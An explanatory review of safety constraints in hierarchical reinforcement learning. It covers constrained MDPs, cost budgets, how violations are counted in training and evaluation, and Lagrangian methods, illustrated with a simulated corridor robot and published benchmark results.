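# Safety constraints built into hierarchical reinforcement learning agents, and their effect on violations in training and execution

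## How a hierarchical agent works and what a safety constraint asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level periodically decides where to go next or which skill to use, and a lower level chooses each movement along the way. This division helps the agent reach goals that are hundreds of steps away, but it does not by itself prevent the agent from causing damage during or after learning, so researchers add safety constraints. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write that research on hierarchical agents and research on safety constraints developed mostly separately. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure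 Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the combination as largely unexplored.

### Learning by trial and error

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) lays out the standard formulation, in which time advances in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and one step later it receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Many tasks divide into episodes, which are separate attempts that each end with a reset to a starting position. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it.

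Reinforcement learning suits tasks where the goal is easy to state but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example. Because nobody shows the agent the right action, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, even when a familiar action would bring more immediate reward. A common but crude way to make it explore is to add random noise to the actions its policy proposes during training.

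A delivery robot, for example, might have to travel from one end of a C-shaped corridor to the other. An episode lasts at most 500 steps. Each step too close to a wall incurs a cost of 1, and the total cost of an episode should not exceed 25. These figures come from a simulated maze that Gorbov and colleagues built, in which the robot is a four-legged "ant" with eight driven joints.

The task is hard because the straight line from start to goal runs through a wall. A robot that earns reward for reducing its distance to the goal walks up to the wall and stays there. To reach the goal, it must first move away from it. Gorbov and colleagues trained six flat agents, which use a single policy to map observations directly to actions, in this corridor. Three never reached the goal. The best succeeded in 38% of episodes, with help from a training curriculum that supplied intermediate targets. Three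 hierarchical agents succeeded there in about nine episodes out of ten. The exact gap deserves some caution because the researchers assembled the comparison themselves and one of the three hierarchical agents was their own method, but the direction agrees with earlier work by another group. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a 99% success rate for its hierarchical agent in a similar corridor, where a single policy made almost no progress.

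### Options and subgoals

One of the two common ways to build the hierarchy uses options. An option, as Sutton and colleagues define it, is a reusable skill with three parts: a policy for acting, a set of states in which the skill may start, and a termination condition β(s), which gives the probability that the skill stops on reaching state s. The upper level picks an option from those available in the current state. The option's policy then chooses every action until the option terminates, and the upper level picks again. Their example is a mobile robot docking with a battery charger. The docking skill is available only where the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. If a designer also wants a skill to stop after a fixed time, the option must track how long it has been running, because the current state does not include this.

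The other design uses subgoals. Here the upper level does not choose from a list of skills. It names a target, and one lower-level policy learns to reach whatever target it receives. In the system of Nachum and colleagues, the upper level issues a new target every fixed number of steps, and the lower level earns more reward the closer it gets. For the corridor robot the interval is k = 20 steps, and the lower level's reward at each step is

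r = −‖φ(s) − g‖

where g is the subgoal and φ(s) is the part of the state that the subgoal describes, such as the robot's position. The upper level earns the sum of the task's own rewards over those 20 steps. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) locates the difference between the two designs in this assignment of rewards: the upper level works for the task reward in both, but the lower level of a subgoal hierarchy has a separate reward for following instructions.

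The formula above contains only a distance, so it gives the lower level no incentive to avoid a wall between the robot and the subgoal or to slow down before a bend.

The split helps with distant goals in several ways, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) groups by the difficulties that any learning agent faces. One difficulty is exploration. A subgoal two metres away is easier to reach by accident than a goal at the far end of the building, and an agent that commits to a direction for 20 steps covers more ground than one that picks a new direction at every step. Another is credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to a much later result. Over 500 steps, a flat agent has 500 decisions to sift through, while the upper level of the corridor robot has only 25. Skills may also transfer, so that a robot that can already follow subgoals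 has less to learn in the next corridor.

A fixed set of skills may rule out the best possible policy, which single actions can always express. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a trained door-opening skill that fails on a door that sticks and needs a jiggle. Training both levels at once adds another difficulty. While the lower level is still learning, the same subgoal produces different movements at different points in training, so the upper level's old experience goes out of date. Nachum and colleagues deal with this by relabelling the experience. For each stored stretch of movement, they look for the subgoal that would make the current lower level most likely to repeat it, then train the upper level as if it had issued that subgoal. Estimates of how much a subgoal will violate a safety constraint presumably go out of date in the same way. A subgoal that the lower level reached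 with few violations earlier in training may now lead it along a wall.

### The constrained problem

One could try to make the robot safe by subtracting something from its reward whenever it comes near a wall. The designer would then have to guess how much a near-collision is worth in units of delivery. Most of the literature keeps the two quantities apart instead, using a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the set-up already described, with states, actions and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function c, which for the corridor robot is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and a cost budget d. The problem is then to find the policy π that

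maximises E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the expected value, in effect the average over many episodes, and each sum runs over the steps of one episode. In a hierarchical agent both levels determine π together, so both determine the expected cost. Nothing limits the designer to a single cost. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024), which trains a subgoal policy alongside a safe policy for long navigation tasks, allows several, each with its own limit.

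The agent has to complete its task as well as satisfy the safety constraint, because a robot that never moves from a safe starting point stays within any safety budget. Gorbov and colleagues report that in the corridor, the flat agents with the lowest safety costs kept them low mainly by standing still.

Many definitions of the constraint, including the one in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), discount cost just as they discount reward, which can also mislead. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at time 400 counts for less than a fiftieth of one at the start, so a robot could scrape along the last stretch of corridor and add almost nothing to its total cost. A limit of "at most 25 unsafe steps" should therefore be written without a discount, as above.

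The E in the constraint matters more, because it means that the budget limits only the average cost. An average budget of 25 lets the robot spend one step in twenty too close to a wall indefinitely. It also does not limit the cost of any single delivery. If nine runs in ten have no unsafe steps and the tenth has 250, half the episode, the average is exactly 25 and the robot meets the constraint. One of the flat agents that Gorbov and colleagues trained had a mean cost of 19.4, within the budget, with a spread of ±50.9. Cost cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide means that some runs went far over 25. Lu and colleagues make the same objection using the example of an electric car on a motorway. The owner cares about the chance of running out of charge, which a limit on average consumption does not control. Lu and colleagues therefore limit the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.

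The survey by Wachi and colleagues describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. The table illustrates the range with four of them, using the corridor's numbers and, in the third row, a 5% tolerance.

| Constraint | Formula | What it permits the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on the average | E[Σ c] ≤ 25 | Any single run may be far over 25 |
| Budget on every run | P(Σ c ≤ 25) = 1 | Up to 25 unsafe steps in each run, never more |
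| Limit on the chance of any unsafe step | P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ 0.05 | One run in twenty may enter the wall zone, for any length of time |
| Condition on every step | P(c = 0) = 1 at each step | No unsafe steps |

The last row is a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. The first row is a soft constraint, which the agent may break on a given step or day as long as the average meets the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that writers from control engineering often treat limits on probability as a separate class.

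When the budget applies to every run rather than to the average, the agent has to know how much of it is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a toy problem. The agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the agent may do Δ units of damage, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that looks only at the current state can't carry out this plan, because the state is the same each time. The only policy of that kind that respects the limit goes right immediately and earns the least. The paper's solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. The corridor robot would carry a counter that starts at 25 and drops by one with each unsafe step. It must never take an unsafe step with the counter at zero, which is again a hard constraint,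 on a slightly larger problem.

Wachi and colleagues link the first and third rows by noting that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. With a budget of 25, this bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee the 5% limit this way, a designer would have to set the budget at 0.05, five hundred times tighter. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, where δ is the tolerated probability and T+1 is the number of states in the episode. If the expected total is zero or less, the chance of any unsafe state is at most δ. This guarantee is exact only without discounting. With γ = 0.99 over 500 steps, the paper's correction for discounted costs makes the allowance per step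 about thirty times smaller. Meeting the probability limit also does not guarantee meeting the corresponding budget. A robot that enters the wall zone in one run out of 25 and stays there for 100 steps meets the 5% limit, but its average cost of 4 is far above 0.05.

The choice of row depends on what an unsafe step represents. An average budget seems reasonable if the wall zone is a safety margin that the robot only brushes, but a budget of 25 is hard to make sense of if an unsafe step is a collision with a person.

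### Training and execution

The agent learns and explores during training, then runs the learned policy unchanged during execution. Under the usual definition of safe reinforcement learning, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt with additions, the agent must respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The difficulty varies widely depending on whether the constraints apply in one period or both.

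Training is harder to keep safe because the agent has not yet learned which states are dangerous, and in most designs it learns this by entering them. In the corridor experiment, Gorbov and colleagues train a neural network, the cost model, to predict which positions are unsafe. The agent first takes 30,000 random steps, or 60 full episodes, before it has learned anything about walls. After this warm-up, the cost model recognises 20 to 30% of the hazardous states. It needs around 500,000 steps, or a thousand episodes, to become competent. The researchers also train it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the agent must have collected a fair number of unsafe ones.

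Most learning methods that enforce a budget on average cost adjust a weight on cost as violations occur, and they typically guarantee compliance only in the limit of long training. Castellano and colleagues point out that the number of violations during training may be unbounded. A hierarchy can also make a single mistake larger. A flat agent that tries a bad action can correct itself at the next step, but when the corridor robot's upper level tries a subgoal inside the wall zone, the lower level pursues it for up to 20 steps, which could use up most of the episode's budget.

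Standard algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state back to any other, but Wachi and colleagues observe that in many applications a catastrophic action leaves it unable to recover. In simulation, the robot can be reset, so violations during training waste only computing time. A builder who trains there and deploys a frozen policy may decide to ignore them, but one who trains on the physical robot cannot. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers formulations in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training, with planetary exploration and healthcare as the motivating cases. Such an agent has to start with some knowledge of which actions are safe, since its first action must already comply.

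### Where the constraint can enter

The corridor robot gets a subgoal every 20 steps, so it pursues 25 subgoals in a full episode. The budget is also 25, which leaves an average of one unit of cost per subgoal. Splitting the budget evenly would be a poor rule because the straight stretches need no unsafe steps, while a bend may be hard to take without a few.

Dividing the budget well is difficult when both levels learn. According to Lu and colleagues, the upper level would have to give the lower level a cost limit with each subgoal and keep the sum of those limits within the total budget. The lower level would have to learn the best way to reach any subgoal under any limit it might receive. They judged that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning could not meet either requirement, and in their own system only the lower level learns, while a search procedure above it manages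 the budget.

Other designs leave the budget undivided and apply the constraint at one or more points between decision and movement. The earliest point is the choice of subgoal. The upper level can learn to avoid targets inside the wall zone, but it needs an estimate of how safe each position is. Checking only that the subgoal is in a safe position is not enough. Gorbov and colleagues found that their upper level learned to pick safe subgoals that lay behind an obstacle, so the lower level had to find a long way round. They added an estimate of the cost the robot would incur after receiving the subgoal. In an option hierarchy, the same intervention could narrow the starting set of an option, so that a fast-driving skill, for example, is unavailable near a bend.

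Even when the subgoal is safe, the route to it may not be. The robot may accelerate too hard on the way and swing into the wall zone. The second place for a constraint is therefore the lower level's learning objective, which can combine a term for predicted danger with the distance to the subgoal. When Gorbov and colleagues removed this term and kept only the safe choice of subgoals, the agent's costs varied more from run to run, which they attributed to violations on the way to safe subgoals.

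Both of these act on what the agent learns, so they protect it only as far as it has learned. The remaining place to apply a constraint is the action itself, just before the motors receive it. A safety layer there replaces a proposed action with the nearest one judged safe, and it can do so from the first step of training. However, Gorbov and colleagues note that methods of this kind rely on hand-written safety rules, and that related methods from control theory need a model of how the robot moves. The layer also works on only one action at a time. If the upper level keeps setting a subgoal on the far side of a wall, the layer can stop the robot from hitting the wall, but the robot may then stand in front of it until the episode ends.

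## How to count violations in training and in execution

To check any of these constraints, a builder has to run the agent and add up its costs, and the total depends on which steps are included. The table lists six measures. N is the number of evaluation episodes, which are runs with learning switched off. Cᵢ is the total cost of episode i, cₜ is the cost of step t, d is the budget, and T is the number of steps the agent took in training.

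| Measure | Formula | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per evaluation episode | (1/N) Σ Cᵢ | Execution |
| Share of episodes over budget | (episodes with Cᵢ > d) / N | Execution |
| Share of episodes with no unsafe step | (episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N | Execution |
| Collision rate | (episodes with a collision) / N | Execution |
| Total training cost | Σ cₜ over all T steps | Training |
| Cost rate | (1/T) Σ cₜ | Training |

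Many of the conventions come from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), offered a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while they learn. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei report that some earlier researchers compared learning curves by eye, while others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. In their suite, a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through a cluttered area, and the layout changes at random every episode. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost budget in their experiments is 25. They recommend reporting the average return (the total reward of an episode), the average cost per episode and the cost rate over all of training.

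*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite and added a library of 16 learning algorithms. It keeps the budget of 25 and reports each cost as a multiple of it, so a score of 1.00 is exactly on budget. Its main tables give the return and cost of the trained policies but not the cost rate, so they don't show how much cost an agent accumulated during training.

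### Adding up costs by episode

The average cost per evaluation episode is the natural check on a soft constraint because it estimates the expected value that the budget limits. Like the budget, though, it can fail to reveal one episode with a very high cost when the other episodes have no violations.

Suppose a builder runs two trained policies for ten episodes each, with a budget of 25 for the average safety cost per episode. Policy A has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth, an average of 20. Policy B has a cost of 24 in every episode. Both averages are within the budget, and A's is slightly lower. But B is better on the share of episodes that exceed 25, which is 10% for A and 0% for B. If the builder instead counts episodes with no unsafe step, A is better again, with 90% against 0% for B.

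The choice of measure, like the choice of constraint, depends on what a unit of cost stands for. B is the better machine if a unit is a little wear on a motor, but not if it is a collision with a shelf. Both shares also ignore the size of the cost. Episodes with costs of 26 and 400 each count as one episode over budget, and an episode with one brush against a wall is counted the same as one with 500 unsafe steps when measuring the share of clean episodes. The average over the worst fraction of outcomes, which Lu and colleagues limit, does reflect how bad the worst episodes are.

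The share of episodes with no unsafe step suits a hard constraint. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use it in *SB-TRPO* under the name "safety probability". Their method trains flat agents for settings where any violation would be a catastrophe, and they argue that a positive budget makes no sense there. On the hardest version of the Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple "Point" robot drives to a series of goals, their agent had an average cost of 18, within the customary budget of 25, but only 68% of its episodes had no unsafe step. The other 32% must therefore have had an average cost of about 56.

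Wagner and colleagues pair this share with a second measure, "safe reward", because an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing useful. On the same task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method that tries to keep every update within the limit, had 86% clean episodes but a negative return. Safe reward sets the return of any episode with a violation to zero and then takes the average. This works when returns are positive, but if an unsafe episode has a negative return, setting it to zero raises the score. For example, when the Point robot had to push a box, CPO's average return was −1.6 and its safe reward was −1.2. The flaw does little harm in the paper, since Wagner and colleagues flag negative values and exclude those methods when they pick the best result, but it matters to anyone who reuses the measure.

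Collision rate is the easiest measure to explain to someone outside the field, but none of these benchmarks reports it as a headline number, and readers can't work it out from the cost. Some of Safety Gym's hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, and others are rigid pillars. Each step in contact with either adds 1 to the cost, so a cost of 25 might mean 25 steps inside a circle or 25 steps leaning on a pillar. An episode with zero cost may also include a collision, because the easier constrained version of the goal task contains a fragile vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost. The simulator does output a separate cost for each kind of object that carries a constraint, and a builder who cares about collisions can count those directly.

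Counting collisions requires a rule for prolonged contact. A robot that leans on a wall for 50 steps has had one collision or 50, depending on the rule. If the episode ends at the first crash, it can have at most one. Collision counts also leave out near misses and the force of impact. Collisions per metre travelled are often more informative than collisions per episode, because a robot that barely moves has little chance to hit anything.

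### Adding up costs over training

Evaluation episodes show only how the trained policy behaves. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should cover all of the agent's actual experience, where the damage happens, rather than separate test runs.

Violation counts from training and from execution can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each train for 1,000 episodes of 500 steps. The first takes 100 unsafe steps per episode for 200 episodes, then 10 per episode for the remaining 800. The second takes 15 per episode throughout. The first is safer at the end of training, but over the whole of training it has taken 28,000 unsafe steps against the second agent's 15,000, a cost rate of 0.056 against 0.03. A builder who trains in simulation would choose the first agent, while one who trains on the physical robot and pays for any damage might well prefer the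 second.

Total cost and cost rate always rank agents in the same order when their runs are equally long, but can rank them differently when the lengths differ. The owner of a damaged robot cares about the total, but it grows with every further episode, so it can't fairly compare a short run with a long one. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate for this reason, while admitting that a much longer run can bring the rate down despite early damage. If the first agent above trained for 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000, still at a cost of 10, its rate would fall to about 0.024, below the second agent's 0.03, even though all the early damage still happened.

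The cost rate multiplied by the episode length is the average cost of a training episode, which should be no more than the budget d. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the rate should stay at or below 0.025. In the example the episodes are half as long, so the threshold is 0.05. The second agent meets it with a rate of 0.03, but the first exceeds it with a rate of 0.056, even though its final policy is well within budget.

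Ray and colleagues count all cost during training, not only the cost above the budget, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk whichever side of the threshold they fall on. When they score final policies, they count only the excess. They compared algorithms on 18 tasks and divided each score by that of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignored cost. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO reduced the final excess to 2.6% of the unconstrained level, but reduced the cost rate over training only to 24.5%. Part of that remaining training cost was within the budget and so was not a failure, but an agent that ended up almost compliant had still accumulated unsafe steps at about a quarter of the rate of unconstrained PPO.

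Neither training measure depends on the order of events. An agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. A plot of cost against training steps shows these swings. Ji and colleagues looked for them by sorting costs during training into bands. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was more often far above the limit than CPO, and also more often far below it. Because of such swings, the final policy's cost may depend on when training stopped.

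Wagner and colleagues report no measure of violations in training for SB-TRPO. They state that safety during training is outside their scope, and assume that the agent learns in simulation or another controlled setting. Their results come from the most recent 50 episodes of training, so they provide no evidence about learning on a physical robot.

For a hierarchical agent, T has to count the lower level's steps, as it does in Gorbov and colleagues' formula. The upper level of the corridor robot records one summed cost for each 20-step subgoal. If the first agent in the example were such a robot, dividing 28,000 by the number of upper-level decisions would give 1.12 instead of 0.056. If the lower-level skills were trained separately before the upper level started, T also has to include those training steps, and the sum has to include their costs.

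### What a clean record can prove

Forty evaluation episodes without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 7% per episode. If episodes are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the chance of 40 clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.072, so a robot with a violation on about 7% of its runs would still pass the test one time in twenty.

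The upper limit is approximately 3/N, where N is the number of episodes without a violation. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 such episodes, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Gorbov and colleagues report costs and success rates from only 40 evaluation episodes, though they make no zero-violation claim for the corridor. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Safety Gym's random layouts help with this, but a robot that always starts from the same spot in the same maze may simply repeat one run 40 times, which is much weaker evidence than 40 independent episodes.

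Rounding can also make a safety record look perfect. For a one-legged robot with a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues report a safety probability of 1.0 ± 0.0 for SB-TRPO, but the same agents have a nonzero average cost of 0.00028.

Running more episodes tests one trained policy more thoroughly, but learning about the next training run requires more seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and each new seed means training another agent from scratch. Ray et al. and Ji et al. used three seeds, and Gorbov et al. and Wagner et al. used five. By the same formula, even if every agent stays within the limit, the chance that the next one breaks it could still be 45% with five seeds and 63% with three.

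Results for the same algorithm can vary widely. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementation of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier against an earlier one on the same goal task, with the same limit and at least three seeds. Theirs exceeded the limit, scoring 1.50 (an average cost of about 38), while the earlier one stayed well within it, scoring 0.77 (about 19). Differences in code, as well as chance, may explain the gap, but readers would not see it in a paper that tested only one version.

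The spread around an average can contradict a claim based on that average. Gorbov and colleagues write that their hierarchical agent was "consistently meeting the prescribed safety budget across seeds". In the corridor, they report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 over five seeds, against a budget of 25. Five costs within that budget and with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 13. If the ± is a standard deviation, as it is in the paper's figures, at least one seed must have exceeded 25. If the spread is over single episodes instead, at least one episode did. The average does meet the constraint as they define it, but "consistently" is stronger than the results support.

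### What distorts a count

An accurate count of violations can still mislead, and the most familiar example is an agent that avoids violations by standing still, as several of the flat agents did in the corridor. Ray and colleagues' rule for comparing agents makes this problem worse, because it ranks every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. A motionless robot would rank above one that reaches its goal every time but breaks the constraint with an average cost of 26. Their four-legged robot came close to the motionless case when trained using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Its final excess cost was about 2% of the unconstrained level, but its return was 0.0 on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Cost should therefore be reported with a success rate or a return.

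Violations during random warm-up steps can also go uncounted. Gorbov and colleagues do not state whether their cost rate includes the 30,000 warm-up steps. If one in five of those steps were unsafe, the warm-up would add 6,000 unsafe steps to the 15,000 of the steadier agent in the example above.

Exploration noise can make the training and evaluation counts differ. An agent that explores picks its actions at random around the one it estimates to be best, and researchers often switch this randomness off for evaluation. Without noise, a robot usually strays less, so the evaluation count tends to be lower, though the robot can also get stuck against an obstacle that random movement would have freed it from. Either setting is acceptable if it matches how the agent will be used. Wagner and colleagues are interested in the deployed policy but take their figures from training episodes, in which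 the agent still acts partly at random. Their safety probabilities may therefore be somewhat too low for a robot that runs without noise.

Cost limits and episode lengths differ between papers. A limit of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe in Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes, but 5% in the corridor's 500-step episodes. Gorbov and colleagues set a limit of 200 for a harder, W-shaped maze, also with 500-step episodes. Their agent met it with an average cost of 183, which means it was too close to a wall for more than a third of the steps. They also raised the limit from 25 to 40 for two Safety Gym tasks. On one of these, their agent's cost was 32.83, which is within the new limit but over the original one.

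The limit also changes what the agent learns. Wagner and colleagues trained several existing methods first with a limit of 0 and then with a limit of 15. On a swimming task with a speed limit, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%, because it had learned to use its allowance in nearly every episode, like policy B. If two methods are trained to different limits, the difference between their results is mostly due to the limits.

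This also affects the main comparison for SB-TRPO, in which all the rival methods had a cost limit of 0. Wagner and colleagues explain that a Lagrange multiplier can then only rise, because the cost is never below the limit, so methods that use one easily become too cautious or depend heavily on their starting values. On the goal task described earlier, RCPO, a rival of this type, had a safe reward of about zero with the limit at 0. With the limit at 15, its safe reward was 1.0 and 71% of its episodes were clean, compared with 1.6 and 68% for SB-TRPO. SB-TRPO still earned more, but by a smaller margin than in the zero-limit comparison.

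### Reading a reported count

A reader who meets a claim that an agent is safe, or safer than another, can put these questions to it:

- Does the cost come from training steps or from separate evaluation runs? A low value in one period says little about the other.
- Do the training figures include random warm-up steps and any earlier training of lower-level skills?
- What does one unit of cost represent, and can the robot hit something without paying for it?
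- What is the limit divided by the episode length? This puts budgets from different papers on one scale.
- How often did the agent complete its task?
- If the constraint is supposed to hold on every run, what share of episodes broke it? An average cannot answer this.
- How many evaluation episodes were there, and were they really independent? With no violations in N of them, the true rate may still be about 3/N.
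- How many agents did the researchers train from scratch, and did each one comply? If only a mean and a spread are available, check whether the spread is possible without a breach.
- Did every method in the comparison train under the same limit, and did the researchers evaluate all of them with exploration noise in the same setting?

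## Training the agent to stay within a cost budget

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes a single number, so it has no direct way to handle a separate limit on average cost. The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which converts the limit into a penalty for every unsafe step. Most hierarchical agents that train under a budget borrow this method from flat agents. Like flat agents, they tend to exceed the budget early in training and oscillate around it later.

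### From a budget to a price

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The budget is then the condition C(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian method combines the two quantities into one:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Solving the original problem means finding the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. If a policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The policy that maximizes this smallest value is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the budget.

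A training algorithm approximates this contest by alternating between two steps. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent simply maximizes the expected total of r − λc, as any standard algorithm can. The algorithm then adjusts λ according to the cost it has just observed:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the average cost of the latest episodes and α is a step size.

Suppose the corridor robot trains with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 25, and that λ starts at zero and changes after every episode. The first episode has a cost of 83, which is 58 over budget, so λ rises to 0.58. The second has a cost of 60, which adds 0.35 and brings λ to 0.93. The third has a cost of 20, five under budget, so λ falls to 0.88. Until the next update, each step too close to a wall takes 0.88 off the robot's reward. The designer no longer has to guess how large the penalty for a near-collision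 should be relative to the reward for a delivery, because the update rule searches for the penalty at which the robot just keeps to its budget.

The method is still in use. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, 2026) combines it with PPO to train a drone within a hierarchical control architecture, and reports higher success rates and better safety than existing methods at several obstacle densities and flight speeds.

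### Why violations come early and swings come later

With λ at zero, unsafe steps carry no penalty, and the agent has to exceed its cost budget before the penalty can rise. In the example, the three episodes were 58 over, 35 over and 5 under budget, a net excess of 88. Multiplying this by the step size of 0.01 gives 0.88, the final value of λ. As long as λ has not fallen back to zero, it always equals the step size times the net excess cost so far. If the robot will stop cutting along the wall only when the penalty for an unsafe step reaches 3 units of reward, it must first run up 300 units of excess cost. In practice the number is usually larger, because each update averages over a batch of episodes that all run with the old penalty.

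Suppose the robot has only two routes through the corridor, one along the wall with a cost of 83 and one down the middle with a cost of 0, and that it switches to the middle once λ is above 3. It takes the wall route for six episodes, until λ reaches 3.48. It then drives down the middle, and λ falls by 0.25 per episode. After two episodes λ is 2.98, so the robot goes back to the wall, and λ rises to 3.56. From then on it takes the wall route in about three of every ten episodes. Its average cost settles at the budget of 25, although each episode has a cost of either 0 or 83. If training stops while λ is below 3, the builder deploys a policy with a cost of 83.

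A real agent changes its behaviour gradually, which makes the jumps smaller but the delay longer. By the time its cost has fallen to 25, λ has risen too high, so the agent keeps becoming more cautious. It recovers slowly because λ can rise much faster than it can fall. In a 500-step episode with a budget of 25, one update can raise λ by as much as 4.75 but lower it by at most 0.25, since cost cannot go below zero. After one very bad episode, the agent may therefore be too cautious for the next twenty.

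Changing the step size or the starting value of λ solves one problem but creates another. With a step size of 0.1, the robot needs only 30 units of excess cost to bring λ to 3, but every swing is ten times larger. Starting λ at 3 avoids exceeding the budget early on if 3 is right, but the designer is then guessing the value again. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) mention a more refined fix, replacing the simple update with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering. The simple update reacts only to the running total of excess cost, while a PID controller also reacts to the current excess and its trend. They add that methods of this family remain very sensitive to their settings.

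A hierarchy probably makes the delay worse. When the penalty on cost rises, the upper level of the corridor robot can respond by setting different subgoals. But it has only 25 decisions per episode to learn this from, and the cost of each subgoal keeps changing as the lower level learns.

### Where flat agents stand

In the 2025 MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng argues that constrained methods often commit serious violations because of the way they improve the policy. Each update maximizes reward, which tends to push the agent's cost right up to the budget. Because the method estimates that cost from a limited sample of episodes, a small error can put the agent over. Choosing the policy that looks best probably adds to the problem, since a policy looks better than it is when the sample underestimates its cost. Feng's method estimates the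 risk of a violation and makes the update more cautious when that risk is high. Feng claims that, in the best case, it commits 99% fewer violations than leading methods at comparable task performance.

Hazra and colleagues give the agent a reason to stop before it reaches the limit. Their flat method, IP3O, has no multiplier. It adds a fixed weight, set to 20 in their experiments, times a function of x, the estimated amount by which the agent is over budget:

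f(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and a(exp(x/a) − 1) if x < 0

When the agent is over budget, f is an ordinary penalty. When it is under budget, f is negative and acts as a small bonus that levels off at a. With a = 0.5, an agent that is 5 units under budget gets nearly the whole bonus, and one that is 20 units under gets hardly any more. The agent therefore has a reason to stay slightly under budget, but almost no reason to stand still to reduce its costs further.

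Choosing the fixed weight again takes some guesswork because, according to Hazra and colleagues, it must be at least as large as the multiplier that solves the original problem, which nobody knows in advance. They prove that with a large enough weight, their method has the same solution as the original problem, but concede in an appendix that the bonus keeps lowering the cost after the agent has met the budget, which limits the reward. In their experiments, with a budget of 25, IP3O stayed within the budget on tasks where simulated robots run as fast as a speed limit allows. On the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, which are the most like the corridor, it earned more reward but frequently broke the constraint, even though it was designed to avoid violations near the boundary. They set a to 0.1 for these tasks, so the result may not hold for other settings.

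Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained training directly in an earlier paper, *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained a simulated car-like vehicle to drive between rectangular obstacles, once with plain PPO and once with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. The cost of a step was the vehicle's speed if an obstacle was within half a metre, and zero otherwise, so the vehicle could pass close to an obstacle at low cost if it drove slowly.

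| After training | Plain PPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 2% |
| Average closest distance to an obstacle, successful runs | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

The constraint gave the vehicle an extra six centimetres of clearance but hardly changed the collision rate. If the test set had 400 tasks, which would fit the reported percentages, the difference is a single collision. In the 2% of runs that ended in neither arrival nor collision, the constrained vehicle braked abruptly and stopped. Angulo and colleagues count this as safe behaviour, which is fair when the vehicle is facing a wall, although it did not complete the task.

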